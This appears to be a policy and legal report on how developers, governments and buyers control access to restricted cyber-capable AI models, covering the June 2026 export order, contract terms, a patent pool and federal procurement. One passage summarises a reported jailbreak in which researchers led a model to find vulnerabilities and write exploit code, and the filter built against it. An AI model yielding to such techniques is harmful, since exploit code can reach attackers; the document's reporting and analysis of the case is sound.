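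Nobody will know these values exactly, but the formula supports starting with a narrow measure. Revoking one tester's key can stop the suspicious activity and does a small fraction of the harm of suspending the whole company, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

The developer can block an account immediately and explain why afterwards. Within a day, it should tell the participant which account it blocked, which term it thinks the participant broke and what evidence could change the decision. It may have to withhold details that would show attackers how its detection works or that it can't legally share. But a message that mentions only "suspicious activity" is too vague. A testing firm, for example, can't produce the right authorisation letter unless it knows which test caused the alert.

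The participant also needs to be able to appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. When OpenAI's verification checks failed in the summer, its support staff could not reverse the resulting decisions.

A contract could match the response to the breach, for example:

| Breach | Immediate step | Chance to correct it | If the problem remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outdated answer on the application | A written request | 10 working days | Suspension until the participant answers |
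| Too many users | Block the newest users | Until the team is back within its limit | Suspension of the team |
| A stolen key | Revoke the key | A new key once the participant has found the cause | Suspension of the affected workspace |
| Client work without approval | Stop the client work but allow internal work | 30 days to apply for approval | Removal from the programme |
| An attack on a system whose owner never agreed | Block the tester and preserve the records | Two working days to produce an authorisation letter | Termination if a manager approved the attack, and a claim for any losses |

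Developers may object that nobody has a right to such a powerful tool, and that a procedure gives wrongdoers time to hide evidence. The second objection is stronger, and it is why the immediate step in each case comes before the participant's reply. If the developer already has clear proof of a deliberate attack, it should also be free to deny the participant a chance to correct the breach.

While the developer reviews a disputed case, a participant whose account shows no sign of being stolen could keep a lower tier of access for defensive work. If the developer turns out to be wrong, it should restore full access and refund what the participant paid for the lost period. OpenAI's current addendum lets the company end access without a refund, whatever the reason, so it has little financial incentive to avoid mistakes. Until such terms change, a hospital or power company should practise responding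 to an attack without the restricted model.

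## What happens when a government orders access cut off?

A government order can end a participant's access within hours, regardless of its contract with the developer. Under standard terms, the participant usually gets no compensation and may have to keep paying. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days.

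### The order of 12 June

On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting out a voluntary plan, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes. The National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, would run a classified test to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers of such models could give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly gave no authority for a mandatory licensing scheme.

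Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

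This was an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something it could otherwise do without one. Anthropic could apply for a licence to serve foreign users, but until it had one, any foreign user's access could put it in violation. It disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

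Export controls cover more than goods that cross the US border. HEAL Security (2026) lists the kinds of transfer that the letter restricted:

- An export sends the item out of the United States.
- A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer passes it to a new user or use within one foreign country.
- A deemed export releases it to a foreign person inside the United States.

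When someone in the US shares controlled technology with a foreign person, US law treats it as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is broadly anyone who isn't a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. If an employer in Ohio shows a German engineer a controlled chip design, the employer has exported the design to Germany, even though the design never left the building.

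To apply this rule to an AI model, the developer has to know who is using it. Blocking connections from abroad wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

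Customers' software makes this harder still. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many companies reach a model through internal tools, coding environments and automated agents. The developer may then see only the company's access key, not the employee whose question started the tool.

Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic had vetted and admitted the organisations they worked for, but it hadn't checked each employee's citizenship. The October rules of its Cyber Verification Program leave much the same gap, because they require a government ID only from the person who applies, and some government IDs, such as driving licences, don't prove citizenship.

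### The government's concerns and Anthropic's objections

An administration official gave several reasons for the order in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

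The other company was Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The worry reportedly concerned a South Korean telecommunications provider.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process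 that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the exploit task on eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. These were the company's own tests, but they are good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They don't rule out that the technique could have produced something worse.

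The jailbreak also doesn't explain the block on Mythos 5 very well, since Mythos partners already had permission for much of the work that Fable refused. The concern about China explains it better, because export controls are meant to prevent risks like a foreign partner passing its access to a rival's intelligence service.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that assesses models. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the changes Anthropic made in June and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.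 If that is accurate, CAISI's view of the safeguards can't have been the main reason for the order.

Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their approval for an is-informed letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Because these letters are private, a participant can't read the rule that has cut it off, let alone comment on it in advance.

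### How Annex A became an admission list

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A. Those organisations' foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's own. Semafor reported that more than 100 US institutions were approved, including companies and government agencies.

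The rule now depended on a user's employer instead of the user's nationality. A French tester at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5 again, but a French tester at a bank in Paris could not. This rule was much easier to enforce because Anthropic could match accounts to a list of organisations. That probably also explains why Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. Fable 5, a public product with no comparable list of users, stayed blocked.

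Annex A in effect became a second admission list. A Glasswing member could meet every condition in its contract with Anthropic and still have no access because the government hadn't listed it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Neither Axios nor Semafor reported any selection criteria, a way for other organisations to apply, or an appeals process. The government's later role in reviewing applications for Specialized Access is narrower because it covers only Anthropic's top tier.

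OpenAI accepted a similar limit on the same day at the government's request, without receiving an export order. It released GPT-5.6 first to what it called a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks, while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

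The company said that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he didn't like the government picking the customers (The Indian Express, 2026).

No customer lost a working service, because GPT-5.6 was new. But the case shows that a government can influence who gets a model by asking. A contract clause that applies only when the law requires a suspension may not cover a developer that agrees to such a request.

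### What Anthropic undertook

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. His letter, as The Indian Express quotes it from Reuters, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
- inform the government of any malicious activity

Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

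Anthropic committed to giving designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and to assigning engineers to help test them. It would also report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which the company measured as blocking the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new filter mistakenly blocked routine coding and debugging more often. It isn't clear whether the filter or the commitments did more to change the government's mind.

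Fable 5 started to return worldwide on 1 July, and access through the cloud hosts was to follow as soon as possible. On 30 June, Anthropic said it had restored Mythos access for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. The next day it said that access to both models was restored, but didn't mention those partners. A foreign participant may therefore have waited longer than 18 days.

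The developer's promise to report malicious activity to the US government also affects participants, because an authorised attack test can look malicious to someone who hasn't seen the client's permission. A participant should ask the developer to check with it before reporting, unless the delay would be dangerous or the law forbids checking. Participants outside the United States have more reason to ask, because the report goes to a foreign government.

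### Is such a review now routine?

No published US rule requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model or admits participants. The government has set up a voluntary review under the June executive order, but it hasn't published the terms.

An official said in August that the administration had completed the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large developers had read it but most open-source developers had not had the chance. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. He wrote that basic points remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops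 developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Kessler's testimony supports that description. When asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he said developers had now seen that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they stay outside the process. Developers can refuse a voluntary review, but since June they have had good reason to expect trouble if they do.

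The legal basis for those tools is uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or source code, as controlled technology. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but his letter applied worldwide.

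Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls soon afterwards, so the court may never rule on that argument.

BIS published a rule on remote access in November, but it concerns chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule now requires a licence to supply certain advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and some other countries. BIS set a numerical threshold and invited comments until 19 January 2027. A rule on models could take the same form, and participants could then check in advance whether it applied to them.

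Congress may also act. Democrats won both houses in November and have promised closer oversight of AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what form this will take. Until a rule is published, a participant has to assume that another order like June's could come with as little warning.

### Who bears the loss under standard terms

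The customer usually bears the loss. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026), a study from Queen Mary University of London, surveyed 20 standard contracts from 13 providers of chat-based AI services, as they apply to customers in the UK and Europe. The study dates from March, so it reflects providers' ordinary terms before the June order. It doesn't specifically cover restricted programmes, but a participant's terms in those are normally an addendum to a standard contract of this kind.

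Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), by a UK law firm, applied the findings to the June order. Several common terms work against the customer:

- **Export control.** The customer promises to comply with export laws, often in general words, although the provider knows much more about the model and controls who can reach it.
- **Regions.** Some providers list the countries they serve and can change the list during the contract.
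- **Suspension and termination.** Many providers may suspend the service where the law requires it, and may also end the contract for convenience, meaning without having to give a reason.
- **Force majeure.** This clause excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as a flood or a war, prevents it from performing. Providers often include government orders. The provider then doesn't have to supply the model, but the customer usually still has to pay.

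A promise about uptime probably won't help either. Terms.Law explains that a customer may cite the promised availability, while the provider replies that a suspension required by law isn't an outage. Even a customer that proves a breach may recover little, because most providers cap their liability at amounts that Marks & Clerk's *Understanding AI provider terms before deployment* calls "tiny".

The payment term matters most to customers with subscriptions or minimum spending commitments. A participant that pays only for the tokens it uses incurs no new charges while the model is off, so its loss comes from the work it can't finish.

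These clauses also don't settle whether a provider may suspend customers whom an order doesn't cover. The June order restricted access for foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended everyone. A company in Ohio whose staff were all US citizens could argue that the law didn't require Anthropic to cut it off. Anthropic would reply that it couldn't identify such companies in time. A contract could limit any suspension to what the order requires and let the customer prove that the order doesn't apply to it. The customer would need an up-to-date list of eligible users, and should take advice on privacy and discrimination law before collecting information on their nationalities.

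### Terms that would share the risk

Bristows says customers can negotiate these contracts if the deal is large or strategic enough. The main tool is a change-of-law clause, which sets out what each side must do if a new law or order affects the service. The customer can't reasonably ask the developer to break the law, but it can ask for the terms below.

| Term | What the developer would do | What it could have achieved in June |
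|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the customer within hours which models are off, why, and what is known about their return | No advance warning, but a quick start on other arrangements |
| Duty to seek a licence | Apply for permission to serve the customer, or ask the government to add it to any approved list | A chance of earlier access, with no guarantee |
| Fallback model | Provide the best model that it can still lawfully offer | Continued work on Opus 4.8, within its safeguards |
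| Fee reduction | Charge less while the customer has a weaker model or none | Lower fixed fees for up to 18 days |
| Exit without penalty | Let the customer leave and recover prepaid fees if the interruption passes a set length | Little, unless the set length was under 18 days |
| Prompt restoration | Reconnect the customer within a set time once the law allows | A definite date instead of "as quickly as possible" |

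The clause should also cover government requests that the developer chooses to follow. Otherwise the developer could argue that there was no change of law and that none of these terms applied.

The duty to seek a licence matters most to participants outside the United States. Bristows suggests that the provider should identify any export restrictions on its product and obtain the permits, while the customer promises to follow their conditions. The developer can get permits more easily because it understands the model and is already talking to the government. After Annex A, the duty should also cover negotiations over lists of approved organisations, even if the developer never files a formal licence application. A developer that doesn't mention a paying customer in those negotiations has done little to help that customer.

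Companies need to test their fallback model before access is cut off. Greenberg Traurig advises them to check whether their policies, promises to customers or rules on handling data require a review before they switch models. They should also look for software that would keep trying to call the suspended model. A fallback from the same developer is easy to arrange, but another order could cover both models.

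A model from another country carries a similar risk. On 16 October, China proposed adding 40 items, many of them in AI, to its list of export-controlled technologies and began requiring exporters to register before certain transfers (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). An open-weight model that a participant has already downloaded is less exposed to this risk because nobody can switch it off remotely. But it may be several months behind the frontier, and the participant would need computers powerful enough to run it.

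### A hospital supplier loses the model for 18 days

Suppose a European company makes the records server and is using a restricted American model to review the server's code. It has promised its hospital customers a finished report in 42 days. At the end of day 21, with half the work done, the US government orders the model's developer to stop serving foreign companies. Access returns 18 days later.

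The supplier pays the developer a fixed $1,000 a day. Under its contract with the hospitals, it must pay them $1,000 for each day the report is late.

Under standard terms, the supplier stops work but still pays $18,000 for a model it can't use. It resumes on day 40 with 21 days of work left and finishes on day 60, 18 days late. It also owes the hospitals $18,000, so it loses $36,000 in total. It probably can't recover any of this from the developer, because the force majeure clause excuses the interruption.

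Now suppose the supplier has negotiated the terms in the table. The developer notifies the supplier the same evening and moves it to a public model, which lets the team work at half speed. In 18 days, the team completes nine days of work, so it finishes on day 51. The developer also halves the fee to match the slower pace.

| | Standard terms | Negotiated terms |
|---|---|---|
| Work completed during the interruption | None | Nine days' worth |
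| Report finished | Day 60 | Day 51 |
| Fees paid during the interruption | $18,000 for nothing | $9,000 for half-speed work |
| Owed to the hospitals | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| Total loss | $36,000 | $9,000 |

The total for negotiated terms leaves out the $9,000 fee because the supplier received work in return.

The result depends heavily on how much the fallback model can do. A public model might still read code for flaws at a reasonable pace, but its safeguards could block nearly all the work of building exploits to confirm them. If the fallback were useless and the developer waived the whole fee, the supplier would still finish 18 days late and owe the hospitals $18,000. That loss, all of it from the delay, would be half the loss under standard terms.

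The supplier could reduce that remaining loss by including a clause in its contract with the hospitals that extends the deadline if a government order cuts off the model. An ordinary force majeure clause might not do this, because the hospitals could argue that the supplier chose the model and could have finished the review by hand. An extension would spare the supplier the late charges, but the hospitals would still be running a server with undiscovered flaws.

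An exit right is hard to use well because the supplier may have to decide before it knows when access will return. If the supplier could leave after 14 days, it would have to decide on day 35, four days before the model came back. At that point in June, the government had just restored access for a list of American organisations, and nobody outside the talks knew when foreign companies would regain it. Leaving would make sense only if the supplier had another model ready. Solicitors Journal (2026), which carried a revised version of the Bristows article, advises lawyers to treat this as a business-continuity problem first and a drafting problem second. The supplier should save its findings outside the developer's platform as it works, so that if access is cut off, its testers can continue by hand the next morning.

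## What changes when a group or a public buyer sets the terms?

A group of participants or a large public buyer can get terms that one participant would rarely get alone, such as a lower price, a fixed list of grounds for removal or a vote on amendments. The developer still runs the model, so it can still cut off access. The evidence is indirect, because the Shared AI License Foundation, a well-documented group agreement, shares patents rather than access to models, and the US government's purchasing agreements mostly cover ordinary AI products.

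### An agreement that shares patents

On 8 April 2026, the day after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), which described itself as a collaborative patent network (Shared AI License Foundation, 2026).

SAIL's members license their patents to one another, without royalties, for use in foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose models) and the software that supports them. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. SAIL does not give anyone access to a model. Members keep their models, weights, training data and trade secrets, as Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) explains. Figma, a design software company, is a member, but membership gives it no right to use Claude Mythos.

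The agreement is still worth studying because it binds competing companies and outsiders can examine it. SAIL publishes its licence terms and membership cost together, according to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). Participants in Anthropic's cyber programme, by contrast, do not see some of the terms until they apply to join.

Any "non-restricted entity" that accepts SAIL's agreement may apply to join, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Members at every level pay $25,000 a year, although young companies may get a discount. The five founders hold the board seats, and eBay, TD Bank and Canon joined as board observers. According to the analysis, it is unclear how SAIL chooses observers or whether members can change levels. Scherer (2026) reported that an outside firm manages the foundation.

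By November, SAIL had 11 members. Even if all of them paid the full fee, it would collect only $275,000 a year. That may be enough to administer a patent agreement, but a group that had to vet security testers and answer misuse alerts would need much more.

### How a member leaves SAIL

SAIL cannot expel a member simply because the board wants to. A second analysis on Mondaq lists the only grounds for ending a membership or suspending a licence:

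- a change of control, meaning that someone else takes over the member
- a "defensive suspension"
- voluntary withdrawal
- failure to pay
- breach of certain warranties, which are formal promises in the agreement

A removal on any other ground has no legal effect.

Defensive suspension mostly deals with members who attack the shared patents. A member risks suspension by suing another member for patent infringement over the covered technology, challenging one of the licensed patents, or materially helping an outsider do either. The patent owner must give written notice, and the suspension starts 30 days later unless the member drops or settles the case. A member defending itself against an infringement claim may challenge a patent without this risk.

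Suspension is immediate if the US government puts a member on a restricted-party list and continuing the licence would break export law. It lasts only while both conditions hold.

A suspended member loses its licence to the others' patents but must keep licensing its own. According to Mondaq's analysis, the agreement is unclear about whether the member regains its licence automatically once the problem ends.

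The terms for leaving are similarly one-sided. A departing member usually loses the licences it received, while the licences it gave are permanent and bind anyone who later buys its patents. However, a member that leaves voluntarily after paying fees for at least three years keeps its rights to inventions that date from before its exit. At the full fee, three years cost $75,000. A company that left after two years would have paid $50,000 without gaining this protection.

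A takeover can end membership too. The new owner has six months to join SAIL or have an affiliate join. Otherwise, the member is treated as having withdrawn. This rule doesn't apply to financial investors, such as private equity firms.

### Which of these terms would suit model access?

A company with a patent licence can use the invention without further help from the owner. Access to a restricted model is a continuing service. The developer pays to run every request, and the risk can grow when a stronger model replaces the old one. SAIL's terms on removal therefore transfer better than its terms on permanent rights:

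| SAIL's term | Would it suit shared model access? | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grounds for removal | Yes | Add serious misuse, false statements at admission and missing security controls |
| 30 days' notice before most suspensions | For unpaid fees and similar disputes | Block stolen accounts and suspected attacks at once |
| Immediate suspension only while export law requires it | Yes | Include government requests that the developer chooses to follow |
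| Six months for a new owner to join | No | Check the new owner when the sale closes |
| Rights kept after three years' fees | No | End access on exit, but let the participant keep finished reports |
| Permanent duties after exit | In part | Limit them to continuing risks, such as stored exploits |
| Admission of any eligible applicant | No | Keep identity and security checks |
| One flat fee | For administration | Charge separately for use of the model |

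The main objection to a fixed list of grounds for removal is that nobody can foresee every kind of misuse. A participant might find a harmful use of a new model that its contract doesn't mention, and the developer would need to stop it quickly. The developer could do this without an unlimited power of expulsion if the contract allowed a short suspension for any serious and immediate danger, but permitted permanent removal only on a listed ground. If the danger was new, the developer could add a ground for future cases.

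### Who can change the rules?

Groups handle amendments very differently. In SAIL, a member that votes against an amendment can preserve its rights under the old terms. The Open Invention Network, an older patent-sharing group for the Linux operating system and related software, doesn't move existing members to new terms automatically. According to its *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*, members who signed before 27 January 2026 keep their existing coverage but must sign the new agreement to get the latest expansion and any later ones. The new agreement also introduces a sliding-scale annual fee for organisations with revenue above $10 million.

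Letting dissenting members keep their old terms protects them from unwelcome changes, but it leaves the group running two agreements at once. That causes fewer problems when the group shares patents than when it shares a restricted model. If 40 hospitals shared access to a model and the group voted to require hardware security keys, five dissenting hospitals could keep weaker logins, and an attacker would have reason to target them.

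The Linux Foundation takes a simpler approach in its participation agreement for a financial services AI fund. Members must follow policies that the governing boards adopt "from time to time" with notice. This would work well for an urgent login rule. But the fund's fees are non-refundable, so a member that objected to a new policy could have to choose between accepting it and losing what it had paid.

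Voting power can also depend on money. At AAIF, an AI industry group hosted by the Linux Foundation, a $350,000 platinum membership guarantees a seat on the governing board. A gold member pays $200,000 and can only nominate someone for election to a shared seat. All eight platinum places are taken. A hospital group run this way would give its richest members the most influence over rules that affect everyone's patients.

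Equal votes would be fairer but would not always produce good security. In a group of 40 with a two-thirds rule, 14 members could block an expensive control that the other 26 wanted. A safer arrangement would let members vote on fees, shared staff and new applicants, while the developer sets minimum security rules for everyone. The developer should explain any change to those rules and give members time to comply, except in an emergency. A member that can't accept the change should be able to leave and recover its unused fees.

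The group and the developer could admit members jointly. A hospital association may know which applicants are genuine hospitals, but it may not know how well they protect access keys. The group's office could collect the evidence, and the developer could make the final security decision. The office could also remind members of deadlines and help with renewals. It should not collect members' prompts or details of their unrepaired flaws, because holding them would make it an obvious target for thieves.

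### Who pays for one member's breach?

Suppose an employee of one hospital in the group uses the model to attack a clinic, and the developer has to pay $1.5 million as a result. If the hospitals share the bill equally, each pays $37,500. If they have accepted joint and several liability, the developer can demand the whole sum from any one of them. It would probably choose a hospital that could pay, and that hospital would then have to recover the money from the others.

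Joint liability gives members a strong reason to watch each other, but they can do little of this in practice because a hospital in one city can't see what a tester types in another. Separate liability is therefore fairer. The hospital whose employee caused the loss should pay for it, up to an amount it can insure. A small reserve could cover part of any shortfall. If each of the 40 members paid in $5,000 a year, the fund would grow by $200,000 a year before claims.

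The technical set-up has to match the contract. If all 40 hospitals use one account, the developer may have to block all of them to stop one attacker. A group that signed OpenAI's current participant addendum as a single customer would also be responsible for everything done under its credentials, with no cap on its liability. Each hospital should have its own account and named users, and the contract should state that one member's breach doesn't suspend the others' access. SAIL already separates members this way, since a member that sues risks only its own licence.

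Joint buying may also raise competition-law questions, especially if the members compete with each other.

### One buyer for the US government

The General Services Administration (GSA) began its OneGov programme in April 2025 to buy technology for the whole federal government. Agencies had often negotiated separately and paid different prices for the same product. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, calls using OneGov a "no-brainer" because one negotiator can take advantage of the government's full size.

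Under the first AI agreements, agencies paid as little as $0.47 to $1 for products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. By May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders for AI products, which made the technology available to about 3.4 million people. These prices are a weak measure of bargaining power, because the companies were also trying to win a new market. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said prices would "eventually increase".

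The three main agreements were due to end on 30 September, and GSA negotiated separately with each company. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI's new agreement lasts until 31 December 2028. The half-price usage comes with no spending commitment and no platform fee. OpenAI said that more than a million government employees already had ChatGPT under existing agreements, and that the new one extended access to about 23 million people, a count of those who may get access rather than those expected to use it. The new agreement covers state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies, so it comes close to a national licence for public employees.

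Anthropic's renewal took longer. Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the company first extended its $1 offer by a month, to 31 October. The extension kept the offer open while the two sides finished negotiating. On 27 October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that a new agreement gave 40% off usage with no minimum purchase.

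Even with a discount, an agency can pay far more than it did under the earlier offers. If its usage would cost $100,000 at the public price, it pays $50,000 with a 50% discount or $60,000 with a 40% discount, when it might have paid a dollar before. Agencies that built the model into daily work while it was nearly free now have to find the money or rebuild their workflows.

In early 2025, California State University agreed to pay OpenAI a fixed price of about $17 million over 18 months for ChatGPT Edu, a version for education. It planned to provide the service to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, at about $1.80 per person per month. A fixed price makes budgeting easy, but the university pays the same amount even if half of those people never log in. Under GSA's new agreements, by contrast, an agency pays no usage charges if it doesn't use the service. The university's original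 term ended in 2026, so it had to decide whether to pay again after students and teachers had come to rely on the service.

The OpenAI agreement also gives agencies some access to Daybreak at half price, but agencies that want the restricted models will probably still have to go through admission.

### GSA's clause for AI contracts

GSA has also written rules that take priority over suppliers' own terms. It proposed the first version in March 2026 in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system during the contract for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing a request on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

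The draft rule would have caused serious problems for access tiers. A government red team with basic access could have argued that the block on its more advanced requests was a discretionary policy that the developer had to remove. The draft said the rule did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights, so it threatened separate filters, such as those on Claude Fable, more than refusals trained into the model.

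GSA pulled back from the broad licence in its June draft, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The draft also required the government to give written notice and a chance to correct a problem before ending a contract for cause.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies to GSA purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause covers new solicitations from 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. An agency with an older agreement should check whether its contract includes the clause. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with public comments, so the wording may change again.

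The clause sets several clear deadlines:

| Event | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| It learns of a material violation of the clause | Notify the contracting officer within 72 hours |
| A security incident may affect government data | Report it as soon as possible, within 72 hours of discovery at the latest, then give daily updates until it is resolved |
| A material change weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias or degrades its performance | Notify the government within seven calendar days |
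| The contract ends | Delete or destroy government data unless told otherwise |

These terms require the supplier to report to the customer, and they are more precise than OpenAI's requirement that participants report misuse "immediately". The change notice could be especially useful. When Anthropic installed a new filter in June that mistakenly blocked routine coding more often, a customer with this clause could have argued that the change degraded performance and that Anthropic owed an explanation within a week.

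The contractor must pass the relevant duties to subcontractors that handle government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the contractor also remains responsible for following the clause when another company owns the model. A reseller of Claude, for example, can't report a change that Anthropic hasn't told it about, so it needs Anthropic to promise to report changes to it within a deadline shorter than seven days.

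The government keeps the right to suspend use of a model "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. If the government ends an order for cause, the final clause also limits what the contractor owes for decommissioning (removing the system) to 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay up to $500,000.

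Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the revised clause still overrides suppliers' commercial agreements, which was their main complaint. For a restricted model, this could lead to a dispute if the developer's monitoring rules conflict with GSA's limits on where government data may go. The two sides should settle any such conflict before the agency gets access, since a developer that can't monitor use may decline to supply the model.

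Outside reaction was mostly favourable but cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final terms a significant improvement, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what that phrase means. A buyer this powerful can use a vague term against a supplier, just as a developer can use one against a participant.

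### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

GSA's March draft followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued.

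The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but argued that Congress and the courts, not a supplier, should set limits on the military. This argument has merit, because commanders would struggle to rely on a tool if its maker could dispute a mission's purpose halfway through, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. It also said that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered personal data, much of it legal to buy, into a detailed picture of someone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore permit some of the surveillance that the company wanted to prevent. Anthropic also had the ordinary commercial argument that a buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can choose another supplier without punishing the first.

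In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order to agencies and the Pentagon's designation. But in April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled how far the government may go in punishing a supplier over its contract terms. Anyone drafting a contract should check for later decisions in both cases.

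GSA's October agreement shows that civilian agencies could buy Claude again on favourable terms. It doesn't show that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits.

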